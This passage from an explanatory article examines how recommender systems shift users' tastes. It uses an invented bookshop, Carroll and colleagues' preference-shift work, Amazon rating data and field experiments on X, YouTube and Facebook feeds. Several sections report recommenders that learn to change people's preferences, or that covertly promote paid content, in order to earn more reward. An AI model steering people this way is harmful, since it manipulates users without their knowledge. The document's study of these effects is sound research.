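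The extra 5 appears only when the shop has both features. Removing the priority from the complete shop lowers the shift by 12, and removing long-horizon training lowers it by 8. These add up to 20, although the two features together raised the shift by only 15, because the sum counts the extra 5 twice. The researcher could split the 5 equally, assigning 9.5 to the priority and 5.5 to the training, but an equal split is only a convention, so it is better to report all four scores.

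Whether combining the two has an extra effect depends on the scale. In relative terms, the priority multiplies the shift by 10/3 and long-horizon training doubles it, so one might expect a shift of 3 × 10/3 × 2 = 20 in the shop with both. The actual shift is 18, which is 2 less.

In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 results, long-horizon training lowered the score, judged by users' initial preferences, by 2.07 without the penalty and raised it by 2.60 with the penalty. Whether long-horizon training moves people away from their original tastes therefore depends on the penalty, even in one simulated world. Planning ahead makes a system better at getting what its training rewards, and the penalty changed what was rewarded.

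Testing every combination doubles the number of versions of the shop with each added feature, so two features require four versions and ten require 1,024. The extra effect of combining two features is also harder to measure precisely, because each estimate uses four averages. If the averages are independent and each has a standard error of 1, the estimate has a standard error of 2.

A real platform can rarely run all the versions. Netflix had tested its updates one at a time before Aridor and colleagues measured them together. If a shop's individual tests all used the same baseline, the shop could subtract the sum of their results from the effect of the whole bundle to find how much the combinations contributed. For the invented bookshop, that is 15 − 10 = 5. With more than two features, the shop couldn't tell from this difference which combination was responsible.

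### Priorities set by people and priorities learned in training

A recommender may favour fantasy because the owner wrote a rule, as with the thriller priority in Mondragón Briseño's thesis, or because it learned in training that fantasy readers buy more books over a year. Both causes may produce the same shift in taste. The researcher can test the owner's rule by deleting it and seeing what changes. A learned priority results from many numbers inside the system rather than a single rule, so the researcher has to retrain the system with different rewards or different artificial readers.

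None of Netflix's updates targeted titles by popularity, but together they had the unplanned effect of moving viewing away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to better models needing less data to match a title to the right people, which helps titles that have a fair amount of data but not the most.

A causal comparison can show which feature made a difference. Responsibility also depends on who chose the feature, what they could have foreseen and what they told users. A bookseller who takes secret payments to promote fantasy knows what the publisher is paying for. An engineer who lengthens the training horizon may not know that readers' tastes will change, but can investigate. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should estimate such shifts before they release a system. An owner who sees a large predicted shift and releases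 the system anyway bears much the same responsibility as one who explicitly programmed the system to favor that shift.

Someone can also be responsible when the measured effect is zero. If a rival shop would have pushed Marta towards fantasy just as hard, comparing the two shops shows no difference, but the bookseller is still responsible for hiding the payments.

In the example with four versions, a marketing team might add the priority and an engineering team might lengthen the horizon. Their separate tests would show effects of 7 and 3, and neither would reveal the combined effect of 15. If anyone is at fault for the extra 5, it is probably whoever approved both changes without testing them together.

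### Whose preferences should count?

In the 2022 experiment, the unpenalised long-horizon system ranked best of the four by users' current preferences and worst by their initial ones. Choosing between these rankings means deciding which of a person's changing preferences to judge the system by. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers in their 2024 paper.

The main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob currently values each showing at −100 and each round of being left alone at 10. Once he believes in conspiracies, he values each showing at 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as he has them would convert him over three rounds, because three showings are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone is worth 30. Over two rounds, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system would leave him alone.

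| Who judges | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converted, if there are at least three rounds | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Converted | Ignores what he thought before |
| Bob at the start | Left alone | Can lock in early preferences |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | Left alone | Can't recognise improvements on that |
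| Bob at each moment, if the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Left alone | May permit almost nothing |
| Bob at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Left alone | Still allows clickbait |
| One chosen version of Bob | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version Bob could become | Left alone | Often permits nothing |

Most of these standards protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and a digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is exercising she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. But any standard that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases the same way, so those that protect Bob also prevent the trainer from nudging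 Diana. A simulation that stores only preferences and their values has the same limitation.

A study of manipulation has a reason to rely on people's initial preferences, since the system hasn't influenced them yet, but doing so can produce strange results. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. The penalised recommender in the 2022 experiment had a milder form of this problem, as it suited users' original preferences better than their current ones.

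The 2024 paper classes the 2022 method with those that evaluate a system by the preferences people would have developed without it. That standard would penalize a recommender that helped someone outgrow a prejudice she would otherwise have kept. The 2022 paper also includes current and initial preferences in the calculation, so the result depends less on any one set of preferences, which could be the wrong one. But the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each set.

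The last standard in the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, doesn't require that decision. A system is acceptable only if every version of the person it could produce would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. The designer then picks an acceptable system that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This is a sensible test for influence that nobody could reasonably object to, but for both Bob and Diana, the only option that passes is doing nothing.

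It could also reject influence that people ask for, such as the crime novels Tomas requested. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot directly represent meta-preferences, so to approve the change in Tomas, a researcher would have to record his request as well as his taste.

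## Checking simulated results against real people and platforms

Suppose a simulation predicts that the bookshop's recommender will raise the average taste for fantasy by 0.3 in a year. Before anyone relies on that figure, the simulation should predict choices that the researcher kept out of the fitting. Its conclusion should also hold under other plausible rules for how tastes change, and the tastes it infers should match tastes measured outside the shop.

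### Why predicting choices isn't enough

The prediction test is too easy if the researcher hides a random tenth of Marta's purchases, because the model can guess what she bought in March from what she bought in February and April. Hiding everything after September makes the test harder, because the model has to forecast. Yao and colleagues note that researchers increasingly split data by time in this way, but that such tests still mainly measure average accuracy on the next step. A model can have high average accuracy and still predict poorly for the few readers whom a recommender changes most.

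A better test is to fit the simulation to customers who used one recommender, then predict the choices of customers whom the shop randomly assigned to another. One experiment may not be enough, though, because whether a model agrees with it could depend on when the experiment took place. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and compares it with an experiment on X. The chronological feed increases engagement in only about a third of the months modelled.

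Even perfect predictions leave the identification problem unsolved. Suppose Marta's chance of clicking on a recommended fantasy novel rises from 20% to 40%. In one model, her taste for fantasy has grown, while in another, her taste is the same but she trusts the shop's recommendations more. If the models work in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click), the first adds 0.98 to her taste and the second adds 0.98 to her trust. Only the sum affects her clicks on recommended books, so the models predict those clicks identically, and no held-out set of them can show which model is right. Their predictions differ for a library that recommends nothing, where the first model gives a 40% chance that she'll pick up the fantasy novel and the second gives 20%.

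The simulated result also depends on the rule for how preferences change. Suppose Marta's taste for fantasy starts at 0.2, and she reads one fantasy novel a week for ten weeks. If each novel moves her taste a tenth of the way from its current level to 1, it ends at 0.72. If her taste also falls halfway back to 0.2 before the next book, it never rises above 0.35 and ends the ten weeks at about 0.27. The novels increase her taste for fantasy under both rules, but the increase is large only under the first. A researcher should report both results unless data on real readers rule one of them out.

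### Ratings that follow the number on display

The shop's own ratings are a poor check on the tastes a simulation infers, because the shop can influence those ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, ran three laboratory experiments on this influence. In the first two, people saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, and rated a television programme immediately after watching it. Their ratings shifted towards the displayed one, an effect known as anchoring. The third experiment measured the effect within individuals. The effect was linear, so if displaying an extra half-star raised people's ratings by 0.1, displaying an extra whole star would raise them by 0.2.

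People's ratings also depended on how reliable they thought the system was, so the effect didn't come only from having a number in mind. Some of it may have been sensible, since a viewer who is unsure about a programme might give weight to a system with a good record.

"Manipulate" in the paper's title means something like "shift". An accidental error in the prediction would move ratings as much as a deliberate one, and the experiments weren't designed to test whether the influence was hidden, careless or harmful in the philosophical senses. The experiments also measured ratings given straight after viewing, which may be a poor guide to what people would choose to watch a month later.

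The finding still matters for validating simulations. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* points out that anchored ratings go back into the system and contaminate its later recommendations. If the shop displays 4.5 stars for a fantasy novel and Marta gives it four instead of the three she would have given it otherwise, the shop will overestimate her taste for fantasy. A simulation fitted to her ratings will make the same mistake. It may still predict her next rating well, because the shop will display a high number for the next book too.

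### Barrier-to-Exit at Amazon

Outsiders can also look for signs of influence in public records. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse*, Rystrøm (2023) asked whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder for people to change their preferences between 1998 and 2018. The study used Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that Rakova and Chowdhury had devised and tested on film ratings.

The calculation starts with a user's revealed preference for a category, such as thrillers, in a given period:

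$$c_t = \sum_j m_j r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the user's rating of book $j$, from 1 to 5, and $m_j$ is how well the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. Amazon's data had no fit scores, so Rystrøm estimated them from how often categories appeared together on the same books. The measure uses an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below the average of $c$ over a moving window of periods. A user counts as having changed preference if $c$ goes above the upper threshold and later falls below the lower one. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the values of $c$ in between.

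Suppose the thresholds for Marta's thrillers stay at 16 and 4, and her values over five periods are 18, 12, 9, 6 and 3. Her Barrier-to-Exit is 12 + 9 + 6 = 27. If her values had gone from 18 to 9 to 3, her Barrier-to-Exit would have been 9. If they had dropped straight from 18 to 3, the measure would be undefined and the study would exclude her, even though her exit would be the easiest of all.

Because every rating is positive, the formula also gives a reader who rates five thrillers one star each the same score as a reader who rates a single thriller five stars. It covers only people who lose interest in a category, so it can't detect a shop that pushes readers into a new one.

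Rystrøm began with about 51 million ratings by 15 million users, kept users with more than 20 ratings, and found about 50,000 whose preferences had changed by this definition. The paper gives this as roughly 0.1% of the total, but that figure divides the number of users by the number of ratings. The 50,000 are about 0.3% of the original users, which is still tiny.

A statistical model that accounted for differences between users and categories, and for how many ratings each person made, estimated that Barrier-to-Exit grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years. Rystrøm takes this as evidence that changing preferences became harder for these users, but says the study doesn't provide a "smoking gun" for manipulation. Ratings are only a small part of what Amazon's system learns from, and purchases and browsing probably matter more. The sample also consisted of unusually active users and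 had few observations from the early years.

There was also no comparison group. Amazon's products, customers and reviewing habits all changed over those 20 years, and any of them could have affected the trend.

### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments provide a comparison group by randomly assigning people to different feeds. Most of the recent ones concern politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 Americans to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; revised version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest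 of these experiments, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit.

Two other studies concern YouTube. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed the recommendations on people's real accounts by playing news videos in a background tab, and analysed 1,188 users (*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*). Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it, with 8,883 participants in all (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*).

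| Experiment | Length of treatment | Exposure and behaviour | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 15–30 minutes | Choice of videos and time spent changed | Minimal change |
| Yu and colleagues | 2 weeks | News rose from 4.5% to 18.7% of videos watched | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Hostile posts cut by 91% or raised by 23% | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points or fell by 2.5, out of 100 |
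| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Engagement rose when the algorithm was switched on | Views on policy and news became more conservative when it was switched on |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X | Hostility between parties fell slightly |

Experiments changed exposure most easily and often changed behaviour too, but attitudes changed little or not at all. Liu and colleagues compared recommendations in which three out of four videos shared the slant of the last video with recommendations split evenly. This changed which videos people watched but hardly changed their views on gun control and the minimum wage. In earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta introduced chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed less content from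 like-minded sources. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

The way researchers describe exposure can also mislead. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), which wasn't a randomised experiment, examined three changes to Facebook's ranking. The share of political posts in people's feeds changed immediately and lastingly, but the number barely changed. A simulation could therefore show a large change in exposure to politics or almost none, depending on whether it used only shares or only counts.

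The effects on attitudes that did appear were small. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, an index of hostility towards the other party fell by 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). The researchers had chosen ten outcomes in advance. If the outcomes were independent and nothing had really changed, at least one would still have passed the usual 5% significance test about 40% of the time. However, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, which is reassuringly similar to the changes in two earlier experiments.

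The ranking that added posts from reliable news sources was one of two that clearly reduced hostility, but it also made users' reported experiences of the platforms slightly worse. A platform that measured only hostility or only user satisfaction would miss one of these effects.

### Switching a feed on and off

In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, raising and lowering the number of hostile posts had nearly opposite effects. But the researchers moved an average of 85 posts a day down the feed for one group and only 11 a day up the feed for the other. If the effects were the same size, each added post may have had a larger effect than each removed one. The two treatments also involved different people, so the experiment can't show whether removing hostile posts would undo the effect of having added them.

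In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of the participants had previously been using the chronological feed, and the rest had been using the algorithmic one. Among those who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an overall index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

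Switching the algorithm off produced an estimated change of +0.02, and the published P value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. That interval excludes −0.12, the change that would have been equal and opposite to the effect of switching the algorithm on.

The researchers attribute this to a change in whom people followed. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts in the study, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, because people who switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) provides separate evidence that following people can change opinions. It reports an experiment that gave young American adults incentives to follow certain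 video creators. Following progressive-minded ones moved their views on policy to the left.

But people had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. For example, people who chose a chronological feed might respond differently to an algorithm. To rule this out, an experiment would have to turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same randomly chosen people.

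Neither switch affected which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identity may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. Stray and colleagues tested new rankings for up to six months, which they think gave people enough time to adjust, but they did not report what happened after the rankings returned to normal.

Yu and colleagues followed people for a week after the treatment ended. News still made up 19.0% of recommendations, but its share of viewing fell from 18.7% to 8.7%, which was still about twice the original level. People watched more news than they originally had because they were offered more of it, not because they had become keener on it. The share watched divided by the share recommended was 0.57 in the first week and 0.46 in the last.

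A second treatment in this experiment, a visible banner that recommended watching the news, had no detectable effect. The background videos changed people's recommendations, while the banner only gave them a reminder and a link, so these results don't show that hidden influence works and open influence doesn't. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, but the study had no comparison group that was told what the extension was doing. None of these studies kept the feed the same and varied only whether people knew about the influence.

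### Tastes rather than attitudes

A person's opinion of a politician may change for different reasons than their taste in novels. A post can give them new information about the politician, whereas a taste for fantasy may depend more on familiarity and on how much they enjoy the books.

The closest human evidence to the simulated bookshop comes from music. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) gave 110 people in southern Europe daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks. Most of them didn't know the genre well or particularly like it. The researchers found that more diverse recommendations may have made people more open to listening to it. This supports the assumption that recommendations can change tastes, at least among people who agree to listen every day. But the study was too small and short to determine whether a simulated reader's taste for fantasy should rise by 0.1 or 0.5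 in a year.

### Access to platform data in the European Union

Carroll and colleagues observed in 2023 that a deployed recommender is difficult to study without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give because the results might damage their reputation. European law has since reduced this problem. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets approved researchers request private data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025, give examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and the results of platforms' own experiments.

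Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and protect the data. A national regulator decides whether to approve each request. The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or children. A shift towards fantasy novels would be hard to present as one of these, and the rules would not cover a small bookshop.

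The law also lets researchers collect data that is already public, but platforms don't always cooperate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

Article 40 gives researchers data, but it doesn't let them order a platform to run an experiment. Article 38 of the same law may help, because it requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiles of individual users. Without the platform's help, researchers could pay randomly chosen people to use that version, much as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's two feeds.

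### A study that would join the pieces

A bookshop willing to take part could answer several of the open questions at once by randomly assigning volunteers to three groups. The first group would get ordinary recommendations. The second would get unlabelled recommendations that favour fantasy because a publisher has paid for them, and the third would get the same recommendations with the paid titles labelled. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the payment, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of labelling.

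A separate organisation should measure the volunteers' tastes before and after, without showing them the shop's ratings. It could offer pairs of unfamiliar books and give each person a free copy of one of the books they chose, which gives them a reason to choose honestly. To measure awareness, it could ask an open question such as "How do you think the shop picks books for you?" before mentioning the payment.

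After six months, the shop would return half of each paid group to ordinary recommendations, and the organisation would measure everyone's tastes again at the end of a year. This would show whether the shift lasts and whether removing its cause reverses it.

The study should also ask people at the start how they would like their reading to change. At the end, the researchers would show participants how their choices had changed and ask whether they were happy about it, then tell them about the payment and ask again. If Marta approves of her new taste at first but objects once she learns about the payment, her objection is to how her taste was changed rather than to the taste itself.

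Such a study would need to be large. Suppose the unlabelled payment shifts taste by 0.12 standard deviations, the same size as the effect of switching on X's algorithm, and a label halves that. The two groups would then differ by 0.06. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need

$$\frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.06^2} \approx 4{,}360$$

people in each group. Measuring tastes beforehand helps a great deal. If the first measurement has a correlation of 0.8 with the last, adjusting for it reduces the number to about 1,570. But many people drop out of long studies. Stray and colleagues had 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, and at that rate the bookshop would have to recruit about 7,000 people for each group.

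Modellers could also test their simulators in the experiment by publishing, before seeing the results, a prediction for every group, including those that went back to ordinary recommendations. A simulator that predicted the rise in taste but not what happened after the return would be a poor guide to effects over several years.

### Experimenting with suspected manipulation

In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 people's feeds, without asking for their specific consent, to see whether their moods would change. The journal that published the results later printed an expression of concern. Participants in the experiments on X, YouTube and Facebook described above gave consent, and several teams report approval from an ethics board.

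Consent is harder to obtain when the subject is hidden influence, because telling the unlabelled group about the payment would reveal the influence, while saying nothing would influence these readers in the way that is objectionable on the covert influence account. A reasonable compromise is to tell every volunteer that the shop may change her recommendations for reasons it will explain fully at the end, and to let her leave at any time. Yu and colleagues prepared debriefing materials for each of their treatments. The advance notice makes volunteers somewhat more suspicious than ordinary customers, so the experiment may underestimate the effect of hiding the payment.

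The acceptable risk also depends on the content. Steering people towards fantasy for six months is unlikely to hurt them. Piccardi and colleagues made some people angrier by showing them more hostile posts, though the effect on emotions had faded by the final survey. Researchers should not randomly assign people to a feed that promotes gambling or self-harm. They can ethically test only the effect of showing less of such content, and the results from X suggest that this may not reveal the effect of having added it to the feed.
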